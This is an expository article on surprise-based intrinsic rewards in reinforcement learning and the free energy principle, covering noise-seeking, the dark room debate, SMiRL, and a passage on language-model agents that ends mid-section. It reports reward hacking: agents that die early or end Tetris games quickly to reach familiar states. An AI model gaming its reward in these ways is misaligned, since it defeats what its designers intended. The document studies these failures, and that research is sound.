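# Surprise-Based Drives and Their Failure Modes: Dark Rooms, Noisy Televisions and Habituation

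## Drives built on surprise, and how they go wrong

A surprise-based drive is a rule that scores behaviour by comparing what an agent (a program, an animal or a person) experiences with what it expected. Some of these drives reward surprise, on the grounds that a surprised agent still has something to learn, while others reward its absence, on the grounds that an agent that can predict its surroundings is usually safe in them. Researchers have built such drives into game-playing programs and robots, and have used them to explain why infants play and how the brain responds to unexpected events. Each drive can give high scores to behaviour that defeats its purpose. Depending on the drive, this may be staring at random noise, sitting in the dark or setting itself easy puzzles.

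### Agents, rewards and curiosity bonuses

In engineering, this subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, in an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The value of a situation is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from there on. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action.

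Trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use the game as their standard example. An agent that explores by occasional random moves almost never completes the long sequence needed to score a first point, so it has nothing to learn from. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with simulated robots. On its own, their learning algorithm had a median score of zero on every sparse-reward control task they tried.

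A designer can fill the gap by hand with small rewards for intermediate steps, but this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match.

An intrinsic reward needs no such knowledge of the task. The agent computes it from its own predictions, beliefs or history, so the same formula works in any environment. The reward that comes with the task is called extrinsic. (An extrinsic motivation can still arise inside the body. Aubret and colleagues class hunger as extrinsic because the purpose of looking for food is to get it.) Researchers usually train the agent on e + β·i, in the notation of *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), where e is the extrinsic reward, i is the intrinsic reward and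 β sets their relative weight. This approach assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber states explicitly in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He knowingly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### Six ways to measure surprise

The word "surprise" covers several different quantities. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions. In their opening example, a person expects a sunny morning, opens the curtains and sees snow. The person may be surprised because the prediction failed, or because the weather forecast now deserves less trust. An agent can make a wrong prediction and learn nothing from it, and this causes much of the trouble with these drives.

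Surprisal measures how unexpected an observation is to an agent. It is −log₂ p(o), in bits, where p(o) is the probability the agent gave to observation o beforehand. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits, and a certain event has 0. Curious agents seek surprisal, but under the free energy principle, a theory of how living things keep themselves alive, organisms act to avoid it.

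Where observations are images or sensor readings, designers often use the squared prediction error instead, ‖o − ô‖², which is the squared distance between the observation o and the predicted observation ô. An agent with this drive seeks observations that it predicts badly. Aubret and colleagues derive that if the model's predictions take the form of a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal equals a fixed multiple of the squared error plus a constant.

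Novelty drives reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, without using prediction. A count-based bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to the state s so far. Plain counting is useless in a video game because hardly any screen recurs exactly. Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore use a pseudo-count. They train a model of how probable each screen is and measure how much the logarithm of that probability rises after training on the screen once more. If the rise is g, the pseudo-count is roughly 1/(eᵍ − 1), so a big rise implies that the model has had little training on that screen.

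Information gain, also called Bayesian surprise, measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about how the world works. It is the relative entropy D(new ‖ old) between the beliefs after the observation and those before it, which is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) under the new beliefs. An agent that plans ahead seeks the actions with the highest expected gain.

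Learning progress rewards the agent for the fall in prediction error that comes from learning. Achiam and Sastry write it as log p_new(o) − log p_old(o), which measures how much better the model predicts the same observation after a training update than before. Compression progress extends this to the agent's whole history, rewarding the agent for the bits it saves by finding a shorter description of that history.

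The reward prediction error concerns rewards rather than observations. It is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward received plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected before. Many algorithms use δ, also called the temporal-difference error, only to correct their value estimates. It becomes a drive when a designer has the agent maximise δ itself. Habituation, in which the response to a repeated reward falls, has a similar form, since a baseline that follows recent experience is subtracted from each new reward.

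### A lamp, a lock and a coin

Suppose an agent is in a room with three objects. A lamp lights every time the agent presses the switch. A lock clicks or stays silent when the agent turns the key, in a fixed pattern that repeats every eight turns. A fair coin lands heads or tails at random.

The agent knows that the lock's cycle has eight turns and gives each of the 256 possible cycles the same probability. It knows only that the lamp has some fixed chance of lighting and the coin some fixed chance of landing heads, and at the start it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It revises these beliefs by counting, using the standard beta-Bernoulli model that Murphy sets out. After a successes and b failures, it predicts a success with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). Reward prediction error requires rewards, so each lit lamp, click or head earns one point. The agent initially expects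 zero points and has no later rewards to consider.

The table shows the agent's reward on its first and hundredth visits to each object, assuming the coin has landed heads about half the time.

| Drive | Lamp | Lock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (bits) | 1 → 0.014 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 → 0.0001 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Count-based novelty | 1 → 0.1 | 1 → 0.1 | 1 → 0.1 |
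| Information gain (bits) | 0.28 → 0.00007 | 1 → 0 | 0.28 → 0.007 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0.42 → 0.0001 | 1 → 0 | 0.42 → 0.014 |
| Reward prediction error (points) | +1 → 0 | 0 or +1 → 0 | 0 or +1 → −0.5 or +0.5 |

On the first visit, surprisal, squared error and novelty are the same for every object, while information gain and learning progress are already highest for the lock. Each of the lock's first eight turns rules out half of the remaining cycles and so gives exactly 1 bit of information. From the ninth turn on, there is nothing more to learn from it.

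By the hundredth visit the coin is the exception, because it still yields a full bit of surprisal on every flip. Its randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise that no amount of learning can make predictable. The agent does learn about the coin's bias, but less with each flip. After n flips its belief about the bias is close to a bell curve with a variance of about 1/(4n), and one more flip shrinks that variance by a factor of about 1 − 1/n. The uncertainty of a bell curve, in bits, is half the base-2 logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the n-th flip reduces the agent's uncertainty about the bias by about ½ × 1.44/n, or 0.72/n bits. At the thousandth flip the reduction is about 0.0007 bits, while the surprisal is still 1 bit.

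Information gain is not the better drive in every respect. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticises surprisal for conflating improbability with knowledge gained, and Bayesian surprise because the beliefs behind it become increasingly hard to change. If a biased coin replaced the original after ten thousand flips, its first flips would hardly change the agent's belief. Bellemare and colleagues show theoretically that bonuses proportional to immediate information gain produce too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The count-based bonus fades more slowly. At the hundredth flip, it is still a tenth of its initial value, while information gain is about a fortieth of its initial value.

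Counting has its own problem, because the bonus depends on what the agent counts. If a screen of random pixels replaces the coin and the agent counts pictures instead of visits, every picture is new, so the bonus never falls. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) allows for this in an experiment that puts agents in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a model can learn; in the other half, the patterns are random. The rival drives it tests include two versions of a novelty bonus, one that receives the agent's position and one that receives the picture.

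Something can also seem random because of the learner's limits. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, points out that the digits of π look random to any simple statistical predictor, although a very short program computes them all. To an agent with such a predictor, a lock that followed the digits of π would seem as unpredictable as a coin toss.

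### Perverse attractors

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designer meant to encourage, as when the football agent keeps tapping the ball. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent takes control of the reward signal itself or of the inputs that determine it. A perverse attractor is a behaviour that the agent settles into and that scores well on a drive while defeating the drive's purpose.

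Surprise-based drives have three main kinds of perverse attractor, and all three can occur in the room. The first is noise-seeking. An agent rewarded for surprisal or squared error ends up at the coin, because only the coin keeps producing reward forever. The second is avoiding stimulation, which is the best policy when the sign of the reward is reversed. The coin is then the worst place to be, while the lamp brings almost no penalty after some practice and a blank wall brings no more. The third is deliberately producing unpredictability or easy discoveries, which requires an agent that can alter the room. If an agent rewarded for information gain could reset the lock to a fresh cycle at will, each reset would bring another 8 bits, and it could go on forever learning patterns that are of no use anywhere else. An agent rewarded for surprisal could make more coins.

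The discussion so far concerns the behaviour that would maximise a drive. A trained agent may learn something else, because training is finite, starts from ignorance and often includes task rewards. Achiam and Sastry accepted that once the world model is perfect, the only surprisal left comes from the randomness of the environment, so an agent maximising surprisal would seek out the noisiest transitions. But they argued that this may not matter in practice, because the agent no longer needs the bonus once it has found the task reward.

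In their experiments, the surprisal bonus did well in every domain. Learning progress, which in theory is not drawn to noise, succeeded on two of the simulated control tasks but struggled on the others. In one of those, MountainCar, the world model converged so early that the bonus fell to exactly zero and stopped encouraging the agent to explore. These results are limited evidence against noise-seeking because the control tasks were deterministic, with no randomness like the coin's. Only the Atari games had some randomness, in how many frames each action lasted.

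### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

The noise problem is almost as old as artificial curiosity. In 1990 Schmidhuber described a system of two neural networks, a world model that learned to predict the effects of actions and a controller that chose the actions and was rewarded for the model's errors. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes the two objectives as opposed, since the model was trained to minimize the errors that the controller was trained to maximize. The design relied on the model's learning to move the controller on to new situations, because once the model had learned to predict a situation, its errors there would disappear, and so would the controller's reward.

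A year later, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that in a partly random environment, the controller will focus on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep collecting reward there although the model cannot improve. His remedy was to reward the model's improvement instead. A separate module estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in a given situation, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate. The controller maximises the expected sum of all future changes, with a discount factor to keep the sum finite.

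The experiment used a toy world of 100 states, with a mix of random and deterministic reactions. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. However, the experiment compared the new reward only with random search, not with the old reward. It showed that directed exploration can beat random search, but the case for rewarding improvement rather than error rested on the argument about noise.

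A 1995 version rewarded information gain, measured as the relative entropy between the model's predictions before and after each observation. A reward for learning can lead an agent to places it has never seen, even though it has learned nothing there yet. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview illustrates this with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds white noise. After opening a few of each, the agent needs only a simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

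Schmidhuber's 2008 paper applies the same reasoning to two extremes. An agent that always stays in the dark soon has a fully predictable history, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise has a history it can never compress. Neither agent gets a reward from this drive, because neither makes any compression progress.

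## The dark room: why a creature that avoids surprise might do nothing

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise seems to do best in the dark, and critics have used this to object to both the free energy principle and predictive processing. According to the free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, all living things act to keep the surprisal of their sensations low. In predictive processing, a related family of theories, the brain's core task is to reduce prediction error.

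1. Everything an animal's brain does serves to minimise surprise.
2. In a dark and silent room the senses register almost no change, so no other place is less surprising.
3. An animal should therefore go to the nearest dark room and stay there.
4. Animals do no such thing. They explore and play, and one that stayed in the dark would starve without reproducing.
5. Brains must therefore do something besides minimising surprise.

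Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, distinguishes several objections within the dark room problem. One is that avoiding surprise seems to mean avoiding stimulation altogether. Another is that a theory that replaces desires with predictions cannot separate what is probable for an animal from what is valuable to it, and so cannot explain play or risk-taking. A third is that defenders may be able to rescue the theory only by making it so flexible that it has no content.

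### What free energy measures

An animal cannot easily calculate its own surprisal. To find the probability of a sensation, it would have to add up the contributions of every hidden cause that might have produced it. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate:

F = −log₂ p(o) + D(q ‖ p(x|o))

Here o is the sensation, x is its hidden cause, q is the animal's current belief about the cause, and p(x|o) is the belief the animal would hold if it reasoned perfectly from its model. Relative entropy is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. An animal that reduces its free energy therefore lowers an upper bound on its surprisal.

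Suppose an animal hears a rustle in a bush. In its model, the probability of a cat is 0.1 and the probability of wind is 0.9. A cat would cause a rustle with probability 0.8, and wind with probability 0.2. The total probability of a rustle is therefore 0.26, which makes its surprisal 1.94 bits. If the animal keeps its estimate for a cat at 0.1, its free energy is 2.12 bits. If it revises the estimate to 0.31, which is correct given its model, free energy falls to 1.94 bits. To lower it further, the animal has to act, for instance by moving somewhere with more predictable sounds. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference, and it seems to lead the animal to a dark room and keep it there.

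### A creature that expects the light

The standard reply comes from Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation among the three. Friston argues that the objection rests on confusing two quantities: the entropy of the sensations, H(s), which is lowest in the dark, and their average surprisal under the creature's model, H(s|m), which is what the free energy principle concerns. The model includes the creature's body and nervous system as well as its beliefs. If evolution has shaped a creature to expect light, food and movement, then darkness surprises it and it leaves. Cave-dwelling animals stay in the dark because they have evolved to expect it.

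Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 and divides the remaining 0.98 equally among eight sights, such as a stream, a tree or another animal. Each observation of darkness then carries −log₂ 0.02 = 5.6 bits of surprise, while each sight has a probability of 0.1225 and carries 3.0 bits. The sensations in a dark room never vary, so their entropy is zero, but the creature's surprise is still 2.6 bits higher per observation there than it would be outside. Staying in the room would reduce its surprise only if its model gave darkness a probability above 1/9, which would make darkness more probable than any single sight.

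This calculation holds the model fixed, but a creature that learns would update it. If its initial expectations carry the weight of 100 past observations, two of them dark, then after n more observations in the dark it gives darkness a probability of (2 + n)/(100 + n).

| Observations in the dark | Cost of darkness (bits) | Cost of each sight (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
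| 100 | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 9.7 |

After eleven observations in the dark, the creature already finds darkness less surprising than the world outside. As it observes more, the surprise of darkness falls towards zero while the world outside becomes ever more surprising. Stronger initial expectations only delay this change. If they carried the weight of a million observations, the creature would need about 102,500 observations in the dark before it preferred to stay.

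Looking further ahead does not help. By the twelfth observation, the creature has accumulated about 12 bits more surprise than it would have outside. By the 32nd, the totals are equal, and after that each observation adds up to 3 bits less surprise than it would outside, indefinitely, because no model can predict eight equally likely sights with an average surprise below 3 bits. Thornton makes the general point in the dialogue that if an agent's probabilities are the frequencies of what it has sensed, its best policy is to find the least stimulating place and never move. The agents that researchers have since trained to avoid surprise in video games face this version of the problem because they learn their models from their own experience.

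So Friston's reply works only if something stops the creature from learning to expect the dark. Evolution could do this, since it sets some expectations over many generations. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, give aversion to low blood sugar and to dehydration as examples of expectations that can be innate. This is plausible, since lineages that settled in rooms without food would have died out. But then natural selection provides most of the explanation for why the creature leaves the room, and surprise is a way of describing the result. Friston accepts part of this criticism in the dialogue. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and he compares this tautology to the one in natural selection, where organisms are here because they are fit and are fit because they are here.

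Thornton thinks this leaves too much open, and imagines four camera robots at a football ground. All of them minimise surprise and see a pink blob, but each calculates probabilities differently. One relies on the statistics of the image itself, finds nothing unusual in blobs, and does nothing. Another expects fine texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third, with a human understanding of football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that selection would favour whichever robot had the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that this ranks the robots only after someone has fixed their niche and the averaging period. The creature in the table supports Clark's objection, because leaving produces less surprise over ten observations, but staying produces less over a hundred.

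### Curiosity as a way out

A creature that finds darkness surprising may still not be curious. It might leave the dark room for the most familiar spot outside and stay there. Schwartenbeck and colleagues therefore treat why animals avoid empty environments and why they seek new ones as separate questions.

The usual answer to the second question is expected free energy, a score that active inference agents use to compare plans. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it in two parts:

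G = −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − E[D(belief after o ‖ belief before o)]

E is the average over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. The distribution p̃ encodes the agent's preferences by giving high probability to the outcomes it wants, so the first part is the expected surprisal of the plan's outcomes under p̃. The agent subtracts the second part, which is the expected information gain about hidden states. Since the agent picks plans with a low G, it seeks both preferred and informative outcomes.

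Suppose that each of the eight sights in the example identifies which of eight equally likely situations the creature is in, which is worth 3 bits. Going out then scores 3.03 − 3 = 0.03 bits, while staying scores 5.6 bits because the creature learns nothing in the dark. Friston's own illustration is that a person who enters a dark room first turns on the lights, because doing so resolves uncertainty (quoted in Lundh's 2026 review of a textbook on the theory, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*).

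Curiosity increases the advantage of leaving over staying, but that advantage eventually disappears if the creature also learns its preferences from experience. If the learned probabilities from the table replace p̃, the two scores are equal after 96 observations in the dark. After that, staying scores higher, even though every trip outside would still bring 3 bits of information. Active inference models keep the creature out of the room in the long run when they hold its preferences fixed and let it learn only about the world.

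Some defenders blur the reply based on the information term with the older one about built-in expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) says that expected free energy solves the dark room problem elegantly because humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. That is the older reply, and it would work equally well without any information term.

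### Does the curiosity follow from avoiding surprise?

The standard argument for expected free energy is that an agent that must minimise free energy now must also plan to minimise it later, and that curiosity follows. Millidge and colleagues test this argument by extending ordinary free energy into the future as directly as they can. Like the original, the extended quantity must compare the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it must remain an upper bound on expected surprisal. Their result, the free energy of the future, meets both conditions. But it includes information gain with a plus sign, as a penalty for changing beliefs, so an agent that minimises it explores as little as possible.

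Expected free energy looks almost identical on paper. It has the agent's belief before the observation where the free energy of the future has the belief after it, and this swap is equivalent to subtracting the expected information gain:

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

In the example, going out scores 3.03 bits on the free energy of the future and 0.03 on expected free energy. The second score is 3 bits lower, although the creature's sensations are no less surprising. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there by construction. They do not object to its use, and they limit their result to discrete-time models, leaving open whether curiosity could be derived in continuous time. In their alternative, an agent minimises the difference between the future it predicts and the future it desires. This objective keeps the information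 term but also favours states with uncertain observations, so the agent is somewhat drawn to random noise.

Recent work on the mathematics supports their conclusion. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that expected free energy follows from minimising ordinary free energy, along with a cost for changing beliefs, if the designer adds a distribution of preferences and a set of "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. These priors are extra factors that make informative actions and states more probable. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the epistemic priors as explicit entropy terms and prove that the two forms are exactly equal. Without those terms, only ordinary inference remains, with no drive to seek information. They also find that the agent needs a separate correction to stop it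 from assuming good luck when it plans. In three grid-world tasks, agents with both the entropy terms and this correction outperformed agents that lacked either.

Minimising free energy in a suitable model produces curiosity because the designer has built the curiosity into the model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes its method as keeping the objective and changing the model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise obtains planning by giving the agent a prior belief that it will follow paths of low expected free energy.

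Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, shows that restoring the proper mathematical form of a free energy to the planning objective cancels the term that penalises uninformative observations. Only the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes remains. Kouw then brings curiosity back through a constraint that the agent must expect to gain at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences. A multiplier γ sets how heavily information counts. With γ = 1, the agent behaves exactly as it would under expected free energy. If its preferred plans are already informative enough, γ is 0 and the agent plans without curiosity.

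An agent with narrow preferences therefore needs little information. In the running example, the creature needs 3.1 bits at the outset, but if it learned to prefer the dark, it would need only about 0.1 bits after 10,000 observations.

Curiosity can still be a useful addition. Kouw ran 200 trials in a T-maze, where the reward lies in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. Agents with the information term always checked the cue first and always reached the reward in two moves. A planner that put no value on information guessed the wrong arm in 18% of trials.

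### Can the reply explain too much?

In 2020, researchers debated in an exchange of letters whether built-in expectations can explain behaviour at all. In *The Dark Room Problem*, the psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) use a point from the philosopher Colin Klein to answer the suggestion that hunger would drive a person out of the room. Hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, since it grows steadily until the person dies, so avoiding prediction error gives no reason to eat.

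The remaining reply is that people predict they will not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare it to an argument by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Skinner said that people talk to themselves, even with nobody there to reward them, because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such an account is either false or empty, because one can say the same about anything a person does. Similarly, a defender of predictive processing can say that people dance because they predict they will not stand still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

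They also doubt that the necessary predictions could be held fixed. When a prediction fails, a brain can change the world or change the prediction, and changing the prediction is often easier. A thirsty person would need a prediction that could not be revised, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". Yet people who are fasting, or who learn that the water is unsafe, do not drink. One could add an exception for each case, but the prediction would then become an after-the-fact description of what people do.

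Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answer in *Controlled Optimism* that predictions differ in precision, the confidence the brain attaches to them. A body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine because that prediction has high innate precision, and the error drives the search for food. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about the body. The brain also learns whether to act or to revise its predictions. They consider this testable because an organism's behaviour should follow from minimising long-term prediction error once a scientist has specified its body, niche and initial expectations.

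Their best evidence is the placebo effect. Experimenters can change how confidently people expect pain relief, and the relief changes as a result. The hunger striker is a weaker case because the only sign that the political expectation has higher precision is that the striker does not eat, which is the circularity that Sun and Firestone complain about.

In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine a dark room with a thermostat and an intravenous drip, so that every expectation about the body comes true. They think people would still leave. A defender of the theory could add optimistic predictions about friends and mountain walks, but these count as optimistic only because the person wants friends and walks, and the theory was supposed to do without wants. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who expects to drink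 too much on a night out may ask friends to intervene. If the brain acts to fulfil its predictions, that person should drink all the more.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on curiosity instead. They argue that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room and accept more surprise for a while. This is sound for a creature that has to live outside anyway, since what it learns there lowers its later surprise. But a creature that could stay in the dark would meet less surprise over the long term by staying, as the table showed. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is, and why a terminally ill patient would go on a long-awaited adventure that can hardly improve any future predictions.

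Seth and colleagues also write that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. Their letter cites *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which traces the term to the way expected free energy is defined. Three of the four also wrote that paper. They concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster rides in detail. They see the free energy principle as a framework, not a testable hypothesis, and think scientists should judge it by the specific models it inspires, such as models of eye movements.

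Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, sets a stricter standard, because a mathematical description may fit behaviour perfectly without identifying what happens in the brain. The brain has to work within tight limits of speed, space and energy. For example, a method that reaches the right answer only in the long run is too slow when a lion is approaching.

### Accuracy and preference

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, simulated an active inference agent and traced the paradox to an assumption inherited from older cognitive science that agents should have accurate models of the world. The two versions of the creature fit this diagnosis. The one that learns comes to expect the darkness around it, so its model is more accurate, and it stays. The other leaves because it keeps giving darkness a probability of 0.02 however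 long the dark lasts. If a model is meant to keep the creature alive, this persistent error is useful. But we still have to specify which errors a creature will have, and evolution or a designer has to supply them.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the literature has been treating two theories as one. In the first, optimistic predictions move an agent to act, while in the second the agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy. These accounts of motivation are very different, so defending one does not automatically defend the other.

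*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the dark room objection against defining intelligence by the free energy principle, or by the maximisation of any internal reward, because an AI agent may settle into whatever state scores highest. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also restated the objection in a recent book, arguing that perception and action must serve purposes beyond reducing surprise. Lundh replies that surprise is relative to a model, and that human models include a preference for light and for looking around. But Lundh also doubts that a bacterium's preferences are beliefs about what is likely to happen, and insists that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. This defence answers the objection by keeping preferences distinct from predictions, which is much of what Sun and Firestone wanted the principle's defenders to admit.

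## Agents trained to avoid surprise: games and language models

Some agents that researchers have trained to avoid surprise end up in dark rooms. Whether this happens depends on how much their world changes on its own and where their expectations come from. In recent language models, it has also depended on a single division in the training algorithm.

### Staying calm in unstable worlds

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with no reward except for meeting familiar states. SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of how probable each state is, based only on the states it has seen since the current episode (one play of the game) began. Each step of the game goes as follows:

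1. The policy chooses an action and the game moves to a new state.
2. The agent finds the probability of the new state under its current estimate. The logarithm of that probability is its reward, so the reward is minus the surprisal.
3. The agent adds the state to its record and fits the estimate again.
4. The policy receives the new estimate, along with the state and the number of steps so far, and chooses the next action.

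The policy needs the estimate as an input because the same state can earn a high reward at one moment and a low one at another. The estimate also lets the policy choose a strange state now to make a series of later states familiar.

In Tetris, the board has 4 columns and 10 rows, and the agent's estimate is a record of how often each of the 40 cells has held a block. If a cell near the top has been empty in nine boards out of ten, finding it empty again carries 0.15 bits of surprisal, while finding a block there carries 3.3 bits. The agent adds up the surprisal of all 40 cells. New pieces keep arriving, so the agent can keep the board looking the same only by completing rows, which makes them disappear.

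After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and never lost, although it had received no points for playing well. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained on the game's penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

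Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they are unstable, with disruptive events that keep happening whatever the agent does. They measured instability by comparing the entropy of the states met by a random agent, a novelty-seeking agent and an agent running SMiRL. In one of the *Doom* scenes, the novelty seeker's entropy was about the same as the random agent's, while SMiRL's was 43 units lower. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, novelty-seeking raised entropy by 17 units and SMiRL lowered it by only 3. An agent in a world like *Berzerk* meets few surprises even if it does nothing useful, so avoiding surprise teaches it little. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

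Even in the unstable worlds, the agents found ways to avoid surprise without playing well. In *Doom*, they learned to die as soon as possible, because death took them back to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower, which ended the game before the board could become disordered. The designers changed the game so that a loss cleared the board but did not end the episode. Losing quickly had served the agents as a dark room, and skilled play appeared only after the designers removed that option.

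Berseth and colleagues used a maze called *HauntedHouse* to test whether a SMiRL agent would accept surprise early to avoid more of it later. Enemies chase the agent, and the only safe room lies behind doors that change position in every episode. Searching for the room was the better policy for avoiding surprise, but SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find it. With a count-based novelty bonus added, the agent learned to search for the doors, and it met more surprise early in the episode and much less afterwards.

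### Two players in one body

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) tested SMiRL in a grid world with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random. The agent could see only a small area around it, so it could avoid seeing the lights. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. An agent rewarded for prediction error was slow to explore because the lights distracted it.

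Fickinger and colleagues derive both traps from one formula. If every observation reveals which room the agent is in, then

entropy of observations = average entropy within the rooms + entropy of the choice of room

An agent that minimises this sum spends all its time in the quietest room, while one that maximises it divides its time among the rooms in proportion to 2ʰ, where h is the entropy in bits of each room's observations. If three rooms have zero entropy and a fourth has lights with 10 bits, the maximising agent spends 1,024/1,027 of its time, or 99.7%, in front of the lights.

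"Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise" tries to avoid both the dark-room and noisy-television traps by having two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward. The Explore policy receives the negative of the reward Control earns on its next turn, so it does best by leaving Control in a situation where surprise is hard to reduce.

One experiment had a dark room and a noisy room with a door between them. The agent started in the noisy room. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for the last 32. Control first learned to find the door and go into the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and walk to the point farthest from the door, which left Control too little time to get back. Finally, Control learned to lock the door during its first turn, so that Explore could not easily get out.

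This skill is more complex than walking into a dark room, but its purpose is to keep the agent in one. Only Explore, which has the opposite drive, pushes the agent to do anything else. Fickinger and colleagues also prove that the game makes the agent explore its whole world, coming within a fixed number of steps of every state. Their proof assumes that the agent can always reach a dark room in exactly that number of steps, so it does not cover places far from any dark room.

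They also tested the method on four Atari games, measuring game scores, which the agents had never been trained on. It beat four rival methods on three of the games. SMiRL did best on the fourth, *Freeway*, where avoiding surprise is nearly the same as avoiding cars. The plots include only the top three of six runs, so these comparisons show each method at its best.

### Paying a language model to predict what it will see

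SMiRL's agents had no task reward. In the newest experiments, the agent ends up in a dark room even though the task reward is a hundred times larger than the most it can get for predicting well.

Language models can work as agents by reading a description of their surroundings, writing an action and reading what happens next. When task rewards are rare, researchers often have the model predict its next observation and reward it at every step for predicting correctly, hoping it will learn how its environment works. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests this method on open-weight Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

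Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent has 50 steps to complete a task and receives 10 points for success and 0 for failure. At each step, it also predicts where it will be, whether it will see any objects and what state a container will be in. A program checks the prediction against the next observation and gives it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The added reward is

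0.1 × (Φ now − Φ before)

If the scores in an episode are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the changes are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.5. They add up to 0.7, which is the last score minus the first, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. The agent therefore earns 0.07 points. The total cannot exceed 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success, however long the episode lasts.

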